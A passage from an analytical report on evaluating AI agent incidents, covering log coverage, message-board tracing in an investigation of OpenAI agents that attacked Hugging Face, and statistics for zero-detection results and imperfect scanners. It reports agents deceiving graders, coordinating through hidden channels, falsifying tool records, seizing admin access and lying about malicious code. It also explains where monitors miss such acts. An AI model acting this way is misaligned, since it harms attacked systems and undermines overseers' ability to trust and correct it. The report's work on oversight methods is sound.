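People who rely on external records reply that many decisions do not depend on intention. AISI could end its runs without knowing what the agent believed. A company whose credentials have leaked must replace them whether the agent was malicious, mistaken or indifferent.

Actions can also be evidence of intention. iTnews reports that after the challenge on GitHub in AISI's incident, the agent publicly claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake while replacing its code with a new malicious version. A reviewer can recognise the deception by comparing the statement with the code. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but a fault in the harness prevented it. Anthropic is less concerned about that incident largely because of those attempts.

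The reply is weaker when the decision is about what to change. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 both attacked real systems, but Anthropic's experiments suggest different remedies. For Opus 4.7, a clear statement of what it was authorised to access might have been enough. For Mythos 5, a reminder of the scope lost much of its effect within three turns, so better instructions alone would be a poor defence. Researchers found this difference by changing the models' circumstances and observing what they did, using the reasoning text as a guide to which changes to try. The two action logs would not have revealed it, and neither would the reasoning text alone, which had misled Anthropic in July.

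A prediction test could settle the disagreement for a given model. One group of reviewers would receive only the external records from a set of runs, and another would also receive the full reasoning text. Both would predict how the agent would act in altered versions of the tasks, for example with a clearer scope or an unmistakably real target, and the evaluators would then run those versions. If the second group predicted no better, external records would be enough for this purpose. If it predicted much better, withholding reasoning text from outside evaluators would make their predictions measurably worse. Evaluators would need to repeat the test with each new model, since OpenAI's results for Astra suggest that the advantage of reading the reasoning may be shrinking.

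## How much a set of logs is missing

An evaluator can use external records and reasoning text to answer questions only about the actions they cover, so the evaluator also needs to know how much is missing. A set of logs can't show this by itself, but the evaluator can estimate it using a second record of the same events. The evaluator picks events at random from the second record and checks how many also appear in the logs. If 80 out of 100 do, the logs cover about 80% of events of that kind.

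An investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion used this method. Wijk and colleagues, two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026. They had transcripts of individual agents and a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate. They used the board to estimate how much of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

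### A message board as a second record

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. Each task required the agent to attack a target program through one specified vulnerability. This was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task started the main message board by posting a request for help as a folder name on OpenAI's internal package server. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to try to learn how the test's grader worked.

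An agent had to run a command to post a message, so every message should match an action in some transcript. Because the server stored messages separately from the transcripts, a message survived even if the matching part of the transcript was lost.

OpenAI copied this area of the server on 20 July. The copy had about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with "zz". The agents' usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix put messages at the top. Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files that agents had split to fit a length limit. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files and about 63,000 other messages.

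To measure coverage, they drew 100 messages at random, excluding files, and had an AI agent search every transcript for the tool call that wrote each message.

### How the estimate changed

OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit. It provided about 80 transcripts and 150,000 board entries, and the team asked for more. OpenAI then added about 200 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data were.

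OpenAI had assembled these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. During the second visit, the team tried to trace 100 random messages. Fifteen were about the attack, and the search found the writer of only three. A closer search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then sampled 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. This search had probably missed some matches too, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the messages about the attack, leaving out about 70%.

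For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It provided every ExploitGym transcript for the two models involved from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's name followed by "zz". This produced 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The team traced 93 of 100 new random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and 6 more to an agent but not to a specific action.

| Transcripts | Messages in the sample | Traced | 95% interval |
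|---|---|---|---|
| About 285, first search | 15 about the attack | 3 (20%) | 4–48% |
| About 285, closer search | The same 15 | 6 (40%) | 16–68% |
| About 285, OpenAI's larger check | About 300 about the attack | 25% | 20–30% |
| About 1,300, to the exact action | 100 on any subject | 93 (93%) | 86–97% |
| About 1,300, to an agent | The same 100 | 99 (99%) | 94.6–99.97% |

The intervals are exact binomial intervals calculated from the counts. For 99 out of 100, the lower end is the coverage *p* at which a sample would contain 99 or more traceable messages only 2.5% of the time:

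*p¹⁰⁰ + 100p⁹⁹(1 − p) = 0.025*, which gives *p ≈ 0.946*.

Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents in their final set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That is a reasonable best estimate, though the sample alone does not quite rule out 95% or slightly less. They estimate that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity, which fits the 93 exact matches.

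The intervals account for sampling error but not for mistakes in the search. The number of traced messages rose from three to six although the transcripts stayed the same, so a failed search is weak evidence that a transcript is missing. Missed matches make coverage look too low, and false matches make it look too high.

The early figures also cover only messages about the attack, while the final ones cover messages on all subjects. This difference cannot explain the whole rise, because only one message out of 100 in the final sample had no identifiable writer.

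### Actions missing from the transcripts

The team had a transcript for almost every agent that posted on the board, but most of the transcripts were missing some activity. One cause was container resets, which returned an agent's memory to an earlier state and wiped the recent part of its transcript but left its messages on the board. Two of the sampled messages came from an agent whose transcript had lost activity to a reset. In its reasoning, the agent mentioned finding messages that it had written but did not remember sending.

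Wijk and colleagues also estimated the loss from the timing and length of the resets. They first calculated that resets had erased 7.5% of the time the agents ran after finding the board. They considered this too high and reduced it to 3–4%, which is consistent with the message tracing. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the reduction, so readers can't check it.

Other transcripts ended too early. Three sampled messages appeared on the board about 30 minutes, two hours and three and a half hours after their transcripts ended. The last came from a background program that posted a message whenever a file-archiving tool ran. The team found the tool call that had started the program, but the program, like the build helper, was still acting after the transcript's last entry. Wijk and colleagues think the transcript was probably cut short, though the container may have kept running after the agent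 stopped.

The team doesn't know how many transcripts were incomplete in this way. Even a short missing ending can matter, because an agent submits its answer at the end of a run. The team suspects these gaps are one reason its searches found relatively little about what agents did when they submitted.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The team ordered events by collecting the times that agents happened to see, for example after running a command that prints the date, and estimating the times in between. In about 139,000 tests on known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours, and the tests over-represented parts of transcripts where known times were close together. The reconstructed order is therefore reliable for most events, but less reliable near the start and end of a run.

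Before the main board existed, agents had used an earlier board on the same package server. When OpenAI replaced the compromised server on 6 July, it also erased the earlier board's messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the replacement, so they could not use message tracing to measure how much earlier activity was missing. Responders can avoid this loss by copying a server before they rebuild it.

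### What the fuller set revealed

Before the third visit, the team thought that "PHASEONE", a word that often appeared on the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. The fuller set showed that it was part of an agent's name. That agent directed several projects to deceive the grader, and while it was active it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that originated with it.

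The earlier transcripts had left the investigators unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. Messages were short and full of the agents' own jargon, so the team often needed the writer's transcript to understand a message and a reader's transcript to see its effect. If each agent's transcript has a 30% chance of being in a set, independently of the others, the set will contain both sides of an exchange only 9% of the time. If the chance is 99%, it will contain both sides 98% of the time. The real transcripts were not selected at random, but the calculation shows why a partial set can be especially poor evidence about cooperation.

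A smaller set of logs is more useful for studying behaviour that most agents share. By the second visit, the team better understood how agents reasoned about the ethics of the attack, but it learned the history of the large joint projects only on the third. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Cotra said the team learned about the agents' complex organisation only on its last day in the offices.

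### Errors in the records and in reading them

The fuller set was also needed to find the spoofed entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These were tool records that agents had falsified in small tests. The true share may be higher, because the search missed at least one case that the team discovered separately. Wijk and colleagues found no large-scale falsification and no successful attempt to edit a transcript afterwards, but they cannot rule out either.

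Message tracing does little to check a transcript's integrity, because a match shows only that the transcript contains the action behind one message, not that its other entries are true.

Agents could have altered the board itself, because by 19 July they had gained administrator permissions on the machines that ran the package server, and OpenAI did not make its copy until the next day. The investigators think agents probably did not change the board in any important way, since every observed attempt to delete messages had failed and agents had little reason to try. But the investigators could not check this, because they had no transcripts from the days just before OpenAI made the copy.

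The team also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material. These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the incident. The rest ran on an unreleased research model. The analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages. At one point they left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and one of them invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk told the newspaper that the analysis was often "very credulous" about the reasoning of the agents it examined.

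Tracing is less vulnerable to this problem than judging motives, because a person can check a reported match against the text of the message. A report that no match exists is harder to check, because a person would have to search about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

### Agents that never used the board

The final figure of 99% applies only to activity on the board. OpenAI selected nearly all the transcripts because they contained the board's name, and the team then tested the selection with messages from the same board. An agent that attacked a system without using the board would be missing from both records, so its absence would not lower the estimate. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the board.

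Tracing messages also gives more weight to agents that post often. If 100 agents posted 600 messages each and another 500 posted one each, a set of transcripts that lacked all 500 quiet agents would still account for more than 99% of the messages. To measure what share of agents the transcripts cover, an evaluator would have to sample agent names from the board with equal probability.

Some agents also communicated through another part of the package server, and others shared files through an outside service or through datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the copied area contained at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through the server. Wijk and colleagues found this plausible but did not check it carefully. Their own search of the transcripts suggested that the other channels carried a small minority of the messages. However, almost all of those transcripts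 came from agents that had used the main board, so the search could not have found a group that communicated only elsewhere.

The server copy might have helped fill this gap. About 18.8 million entries did not begin with "zz". Most did not look like messages, but the vast majority seemed to come from agents trying to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. Investigators could draw a random sample of these entries and search all ExploitGym transcripts for the actions that produced them. This would include agents that misused the server without joining the board, but not those that never misused it.

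### Estimating what neither record contains

If two records are independent enough, an evaluator can estimate how many events are missing from both. Suppose a search of transcripts finds 40 unauthorised file reads in a set of runs, a recorder on the host machine logs 50, and 32 appear on both lists. The search found 32 of the recorder's 50 reads, or 64%. If it also found 64% of all the reads, there were 40 / 0.64 = 62.5 in total. The two lists together contain 58 different reads, so an estimated 4.5 are missing from both.

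In general, let *n₁* and *n₂* be the number of events on each list and *m* the number on both. The two-list estimate of the total is

*N = n₁ · n₂ / m*.

In the example, the two lists together contain 40 + 50 − 32 = 58 different reads. The estimate of 62.5 therefore implies that about 4.5 reads are on neither list.

This calculation assumes that an event's presence on one list does not affect its chance of being on the other. But some events may be easy for both methods to detect, or each method may detect events that the other tends to miss. The table shows the effect in three hypothetical cases where the true number of events is 100.

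| How the lists detect events | List 1 | List 2 | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each list independently detects half of all events | 50 | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| Each list detects 80% of one half of the events and 20% of the other half, and the same events are easy for both | 50 | 50 | 34 | 74 |
| Each list detects 80% of one half and 20% of the other, but events that are easy for one are hard for the other | 50 | 50 | 16 | 156 |

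In the 74 case, the lists share many events because both detect the obvious ones. The large overlap makes each list look more complete than it is. In the 156 case, the small overlap makes both look less complete. For large numbers of events, the estimate is approximately

*true total × P(on list 2) / P(on list 2, given that it is on list 1)*.

Estimates based on records of agent behaviour probably tend to be too low. An action in an outside service may leave no trace in the transcript or the host's records, and two recorders in the same container may both lose their entries in a reset. If another 30 unauthorised reads happened on a machine that neither method covered, the counts would still be 40, 50 and 32, and the formula would still give 62.5, but the real total would be about 92.5.

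The formula also depends on matching events correctly. If a reviewer failed to match 8 of the 32 shared reads, *m* would fall to 24 and the estimate would rise to 83. Wijk and colleagues had a related difficulty when they built a database of messages from the transcripts. It contained about 110,000 apparently different messages, many more than they had identified on the board. Some were duplicates, and others were probably messages that agents had tried and failed to post. Shared tool-call identifiers would prevent many of these errors.

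Investigators could not learn how many agents misbehaved without using the board by applying the two-list formula to the transcripts and the board, because both lists depended on the board. They would need a list from another source, such as network logs for all ExploitGym runs.

### Who chooses the logs

Wijk and colleagues could measure how much activity was missing from the first 285 transcripts only because they also had the full board. Without it, they would have had many transcripts about the intrusion but no independent way to discover that most of the activity was missing. A company's terms for access to its logs therefore affect whether outsiders can tell how complete the evidence is.

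OpenAI set the period of the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the agreement limited the team to seven questions about what the agents did, how they reasoned and cooperated, and whether they concealed their actions. The team could not investigate whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced it, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. It could request data from OpenAI's systems but not retrieve it directly. It also could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers did not have access to the model either.

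According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR asked before the investigation that independent investigators be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and eventually received a nearly complete set of transcripts for agents on the board, but it did not get access to the main model or its training data.

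According to a New York Times story carried by the Indian Express, the team could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, said the investigation covered a small part of what had happened, and arguably not the most important part. He was more concerned about the later period, when agents took over much of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, argued that if outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, AI companies can give them access too. OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use what it had learned to support future investigations.

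METR's account is more favourable to OpenAI but describes a conflict of interest. OpenAI twice invited the team back, shared raw reasoning text and raised the limits on how fast the team could analyse data. The team took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could redact non-public information and commented on the report's tone and emphasis. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that concern about discouraging future invitations influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. The conflict calls for more caution about the report's tone than about a count such as 93 out of 100, although outsiders can't repeat the count without the data.

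The terms were better than those of an earlier review in one respect. When METR (2025) assessed OpenAI's safety experiments on an openly released model, its nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI to approve the published account. In 2026, OpenAI agreed at the start that the team could describe the general scope and terms.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced longer assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that this falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to, and it can withhold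 information for security or technical reasons or to protect intellectual property. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms support the article's basic complaint that access is limited.

Some of the terms protect the assessors' ability to report such limits. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions. METR's first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts). For that run, METR will have access to records of training and test attempts and to the records of OpenAI's monitors. It could compare the two to see what the monitors missed, but the result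 would not apply to other training runs.

To measure coverage, an evaluator needs a list of every run in the period, the rule the company used to select the logs, and a second record that the evaluator can sample itself. A company could meet these conditions and still keep most of its transcripts confidential by letting the evaluator choose runs at random from the full list and read only those transcripts.

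## What can be concluded when no bad behaviour is found

Suppose an evaluator searches every run in a random sample of an agent's runs for a behaviour such as stealing access keys, and finds no cases. The agent may never do this, it may do it so rarely that the sample contained no cases by chance, or the search may have missed some. The evaluator can calculate a statistical upper limit on how often the agent does it, but that limit can allow for missed cases only if the evaluator knows how often the search misses them.

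### An upper limit after zero detections

Let *p* be the probability that the agent steals keys in any one run, and let *n* be the number of runs. If the runs are independent and the search misses nothing, the probability of finding no cases is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The evaluator can rule out any value of *p* that would have made a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives is the solution of

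*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*, which for small *p* gives *p ≈ 3/n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 500 clean runs, the upper limit is 0.6%.

Doctors have used this "rule of three" for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications, and stated it for samples of more than 30.

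A search that misses some cases needs a correction. Let *d* be its sensitivity, measured over the whole route from action to detection. If the logs record 80% of cases and a scanner flags 75% of the recorded ones, *d* is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. A run then produces a detection with probability *p·d*, and the upper limit becomes

*p ≈ 3/(n·d)*.

With 500 runs and a sensitivity of *d* = 0.6, the limit rises from 0.6% to 1%. But the sensitivity is an estimate. An evaluator who plants 50 cases and finds 30 can be 95% confident only that *d* lies between about 0.45 and 0.74. At 0.45, the limit is 1.3%.

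If the agent steals the keys through a channel that nobody recorded, *d* is zero and the test sets no upper limit on the rate of theft. Any rate from 0 to 100% would produce the same clean result, whether the evaluator did 500 runs or 500,000. Evaluators who search only transcripts for thefts like the one in the build-helper example are in this position.

Even with a perfect search, a small number of runs proves little. In the July test where agents attacked real targets, AISI did 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which left 44 for the other five models, or about nine each. AISI attributed none of the unsanctioned actions to those five. For a model with nine clean runs, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 28% on the rate of runs with unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. A model with the same rate would have about a 12% chance of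 taking none in nine independent runs.

### What the 95% means

The 95% figure means that if the true rate were 0.6%, about 95% of repeated 500-run tests would find at least one case. It doesn't follow that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.6%. To claim that, an evaluator needs a prior, which is a judgement made before the test about how likely each possible rate is.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that a prior should include whatever the analyst already knows, partly because priors meant to express ignorance can give different estimates. After 500 clean runs, a prior that treats every rate as equally likely gives an average estimate of 0.2%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.1%.

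Tests of an agent's previous version usually provide some evidence about the new one. Suppose the previous version stole keys in 5 of 500 runs, and the evaluator found no thefts in 500 runs of the new version. If the evaluator gives the old runs full weight, the estimated theft rate for the new version is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%. If the evaluator thinks the new version is very different and gives the old runs a tenth of their weight, the estimate falls to about 0.1%. The choice of weight is open to argument, so the evaluator should publish it.

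*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that adding or comparing upper limits also misleads people. Suppose no key theft is found in an agent's 500 coding runs or its 500 email runs, so the upper limit for each task is about 0.6%. For an agent that does one task of each kind, the upper limit is still about 0.6%. Adding the two limits gives 1.2%, which is too high because if both rates were 0.6%, the chance of finding no theft in all 1,000 runs would have been only 0.25%.

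Comparing one agent's upper limit with another agent's observed rate is misleading. An agent with no cases of bad behaviour in 100 runs has an upper limit of 3%, while an agent with two cases in 100 runs has an observed rate of 2%. Comparing these two figures would make the first agent seem more dangerous.

### Finding six runs among 141,006

The rule of three concerns what an agent would do in further runs. A company with a large archive of transcripts may just want to know whether any of them contains an incident. If *k* runs contain one and a reviewer reads a random fraction *f* of the archive, the chance of including at least one affected run is

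*1 − (1 − f)ᵏ*.

In July, Anthropic reported six affected runs among 141,006. Four belonged to one incident, and each of the other two was a separate incident. The table shows how likely a random sample would have been to include them.

| Runs read | Share of the archive | Chance of including at least one affected run | Chance of including all three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 4% | Less than 0.001% |
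| 10,000 | 7% | 36% | 0.1% |
| 55,400 | 39% | 95% | 13% |
| 137,400 | 97% | More than 99.9% | 95% |

Reviewing 1,000 transcripts is a lot of work, and 96% of the time the reviewers would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

The table's figures are based on six affected runs, but Anthropic later found a seventh in a set of transcripts that its first search had left out. No sample from the original 141,006, however large, could have included it. The first search may also have failed to recognise some affected runs in the archive. If the archive contained 12 affected runs instead of six, a sample of 1,000 would have had an 8% chance of including at least one, and a sample would have needed to cover 22% of the archive to have a 95% chance.

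The table's figures also depend on readers recognising every affected run they read. Each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model, so a tired reader could easily miss the important step. The model's reasoning could also mislead a reader, as it would have misled one of Anthropic's monitors in the PyPI case. If readers recognise only half of the affected runs they read, the chance of finding one by reading 1,000 runs falls to 2%, and a 95% chance requires reading 79% of the archive.

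Scanning every transcript eliminates sampling error, but the scanner can still miss bad behaviour. If its misses are independent, a scanner with sensitivity *d* overlooks all *k* affected runs with probability *(1 − d)ᵏ*. With *d* = 0.6 and three affected runs, that probability is 6.4%, so a clean scan of a whole archive doesn't quite rule out three affected runs at the 95% confidence level.

Anthropic's later scan of 481 million transcripts found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. A scan that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four known ones 5% of the time, and would miss all of another four about 8% of the time. The known incidents were also a favourable test, because Anthropic had found them by searching transcripts and knew what they looked like before the larger scan. The result is good evidence that such incidents were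 very rare in the archive, but weaker evidence that there were exactly four.

### Correcting a rate for the scanner's mistakes

A scanner rarely returns a true zero, because it usually raises some false alarms. Its specificity is the share of runs without the behaviour that it correctly leaves unflagged. Let *θ* be the true share of runs with the behaviour. The share that the scanner flags is then

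*observed = θ · sensitivity + (1 − θ) · (1 − specificity)*,

where the last term is the false alarms. Solving for *θ* gives

*θ = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*.

If a scanner with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 4% of runs, the corrected rate is 0.03/0.59, or about 5.1%. In 10,000 runs, there would be about 508 real cases, of which the scanner catches 305 and misses 203. It also flags 95 of the 9,492 clean runs, for a total of 400 flagged runs.

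Rogan and Gladen proposed the correction in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and treats it as the classic way to estimate how common something is from imperfect measurements.

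For rare behaviour, the result depends heavily on the specificity. The next table keeps the observed rate at 4% and the sensitivity at 0.6.

| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 6.7% |
| 0.99 | 5.1% |
| 0.98 | 3.4% |
| 0.97 | 1.8% |
| 0.96 | 0% |

An evaluator who runs the scanner on 100 clean transcripts and gets one false alarm would estimate a specificity of 0.99. The 95% interval runs from about 0.946 to 0.9997, which covers nearly the whole table. With 100 clean transcripts, the evaluator therefore can't tell whether a behaviour occurs in one run out of 15 or never occurs.

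If the observed rate is lower than the false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. It applies the correction to an automated judge's estimate of how many of 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The judge had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, so any observed rate below the false-alarm rate of 3.2% becomes zero. This is reasonable for a common feature such as overlap between reviews, but in a search for misbehaviour, a reader could mistake the zero for a finding that the agent behaved well, when a real rate of 1% might have been indistinguishable from false alarms.

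Evaluators can avoid much of this trouble by having people check every flag, as CAISI did in its search for cheating. Once the false alarms are removed, evaluators only need to divide the confirmed rate by the sensitivity to estimate the true rate. In the example, people would confirm 305 cases in 10,000 runs, and 3.05% divided by 0.6 is again 5.1%.

### How far the correction can be trusted

The corrected rate is uncertain because the evaluator estimates the flag rate, sensitivity and specificity from samples. Lee and colleagues give an interval that accounts for this. Suppose the scanner flags 20 of 500 runs, and the evaluator has measured its sensitivity on 50 transcripts with the behaviour and its specificity on 200 without it. The corrected rate is still 5.1%, but the interval runs from roughly 1% to 9%.

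They also work out how to divide a fixed labelling budget. In this example, the interval is narrowest when the evaluator labels nearly four clean transcripts for each one that contains the behaviour. Evaluators who collect only examples of misbehaviour will estimate the sensitivity well but the specificity poorly.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. For six models, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were wide, averaging between 18 and 27 percentage points.

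The correction is useful for log analysis partly because the validation set can contain far more misbehaviour than the real runs. Lee and colleagues show that this difference does not bias the correction, as long as the judge has the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate in both sets. Several other methods become biased when the sets differ in this way.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) covers the case where the mistakes are not equally frequent. Fiedler measures the judge's quality by the denominator of the formula, *J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of 1/*J* points in the corrected rate.

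In Fiedler's tests on biology questions, the same judge had a *J* of 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. When he corrected both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them, the less accurate model could be ranked higher with high confidence. In simulations with a weak judge and a large difference in *J* between the models, the corrected scores gave a worse comparison than the raw scores.

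Fiedler advises labelling some answers from every model and reporting *J* for each before relying on a shared correction. The same caution applies to transcript scanners, because a scanner tuned on a model that announces its shortcuts may do much worse on one that describes them as routine work. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra often did the latter. The published tests of the correction used short answers, but agent transcripts can be thousands of times longer. Dubois and colleagues list the effect of transcript length on scanner reliability as an open question.

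### Runs that affect one another

All the limits above assume independent runs. Runs are not independent if they share something that one agent can change and another can use. For example, an agent may leave a tool in a package cache that later runs also use. In AISI's test, agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left on GitHub, and OpenAI's agents recruited one another through their message board. A shared fault in the task also makes runs dependent, even if the agents don't communicate. The four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company all had a fictional target whose name matched that company's website.

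A batch of clean runs is weaker evidence if the runs are not independent, because they may all be clean for the same reason. Suppose agents misbehave only after one of them has posted a shortcut on a public site. If no agent posts one during a batch of 50 runs, all 50 will be clean, and the evaluator learns little more than one run would have shown.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 if one run's conduct tells you nothing about the others in its batch, and 1 if either all of them misbehave or none do. For *n* runs in batches of *m*, the effective number of independent runs is

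*n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*.

For 500 runs in batches of 50 with *ρ* = 0.1, the effective number of runs is 500/5.9, or about 85. This correlation raises the upper limit after a clean result nearly sixfold, from 0.6% to 3.5%. With a sensitivity of 0.6, the limit rises further to 5.9%.

The 3.5% limit is approximate because different patterns across batches can produce the same correlation. It is about right if a few batches have a serious problem and the rest have none, as one would expect from a public post or a shared account. If the rate varies smoothly from batch to batch (following a beta distribution), the limit is closer to 1.7%.

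A harder problem is that a clean result gives no information about *ρ*, because there are no cases to form clusters. A common way to handle dependent data is to resample whole groups, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does by repeatedly drawing 82 papers at random, with all the pairs that belong to each. But if every batch is clean, every resample will be clean too, and the resulting interval runs from zero to zero.

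The evaluator can estimate *ρ* from a related behaviour that did occur, or from an earlier model. The evaluator can also count batches instead of runs. If the batches are independent, ten with no misbehaviour found support an upper limit of about 26% on the share of batches with any detectable misbehaviour, whatever the correlation within them. Preventing runs from influencing one another is usually better, by giving each run its own credentials and a fresh cache and by blocking sites where agents can leave messages.

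### Behaviour that nobody thought to plant

To measure sensitivity, evaluators need runs that they know contain the behaviour. Real examples may be scarce, so Dubois and colleagues suggest synthetic ones for rare categories. The resulting figure measures how well the search finds cases that somebody imagined. People who plant cases tend to choose actions that the logs record and the scanner's instructions describe, whereas an agent that misbehaves on its own may take actions that the logs omit or the instructions don't cover.

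A sensitivity of 0.6 can also mean different things. The scanner may have a 60% chance of catching any given theft, in which case doubling the number of clean runs halves the upper limit on thefts. Or it may catch every theft by command line and none by background process, if command-line thefts make up 60% of the planted cases. More clean runs would then keep lowering the limit on command-line thefts but set no limit on thefts by background process.

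If a share *w* of real cases resembles the planted ones, the overall sensitivity is

*d = w·d₁ + (1 − w)·d₂*,

where *d₁* is the sensitivity for planted cases and *d₂* is the sensitivity for all others. With *d₁* = 0.9, *d₂* = 0.2 and half the real cases of each kind, *d* is 0.55. An evaluator who used 0.9 would report a limit of 0.67% after 500 clean runs, when the correct figure is 1.1%. The planted cases give no estimate of *w* or *d₂*.

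Tests can miss severe misconduct if they leave out the conditions in which it occurs. Anthropic says its tests before release had never included a hacking exercise that had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. The incidents happened under those conditions, and the tests gave no warning of misconduct that severe. Anthropic has since added such an exercise, but expects that other gaps in its tests remain.

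Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts is a partial remedy, because a person may notice a theft that the scanner's instructions don't describe. If a careful reader finds no thefts in 300 of these transcripts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the share of unflagged transcripts that contain one. This limit doesn't depend on planted cases, but it holds only if the reader would recognise a theft and the transcript recorded it. Incidents discovered another way, such as through a network alert or a victim's complaint, can also be used to test the scanner, as long as nobody has already used them to adjust it.

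A scanner's measured sensitivity can also go out of date. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to revalidate the whole scanner whenever they change the model behind it. Researchers still haven't settled how many validation cases are enough. Dubois and colleagues used 25% of their dataset, following earlier work by METR researchers, but a fixed percentage may still contain very few examples of a rare behaviour.

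### How to word a negative result

Investigators could write "We found no evidence of theft" after a thorough search or after no search at all. The incident reports of 2026 contain both cautious and strong negative statements. AISI wrote that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm", which leaves open the possibility that harm occurred where AISI could not look. In the same report, AISI wrote that "no agents tried to break out of" its test environment. This second claim covers everything the agents did in 122 runs, so supporting it requires far better records than supporting the first.

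In its assessment, Anthropic similarly reports that the large scan "found no other cases of similar or worse severity", which claims only what the search found. Anthropic also says that Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions" in the four incidents. That claim is more plausible for these incidents than it would be for 481 million transcripts, because people can read seven runs closely. But Anthropic had studied the fourth incident only briefly by then, so "we saw no attempt" would have matched its evidence better.

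The wordings below are ordered from weakest to strongest. Their example is a test of 500 runs and a search that found 30 of 50 planted thefts.

| Wording | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| "Nobody reported a theft of keys." | A way for people to report one |
| "We searched 500 transcripts for thefts of keys and confirmed none." | A definition of theft, a list of the runs and how they were chosen, the scanner's version, and a person's check of every flag |
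| "We confirmed none in 500 runs, with a search that found 30 of 50 planted thefts." | All of that, and planted cases that nobody used to tune the search |
| "In similar runs, the agent steals keys at most about 1% of the time, with 95% confidence, if our search detects 60% of thefts." | Independent runs or a correction for dependence, and grounds for thinking that the sensitivity holds for real thefts |
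| "The agent stole no keys in these 500 runs." | Records of every channel it could have used, evidence that the recorders worked throughout, and a check that misses nothing |
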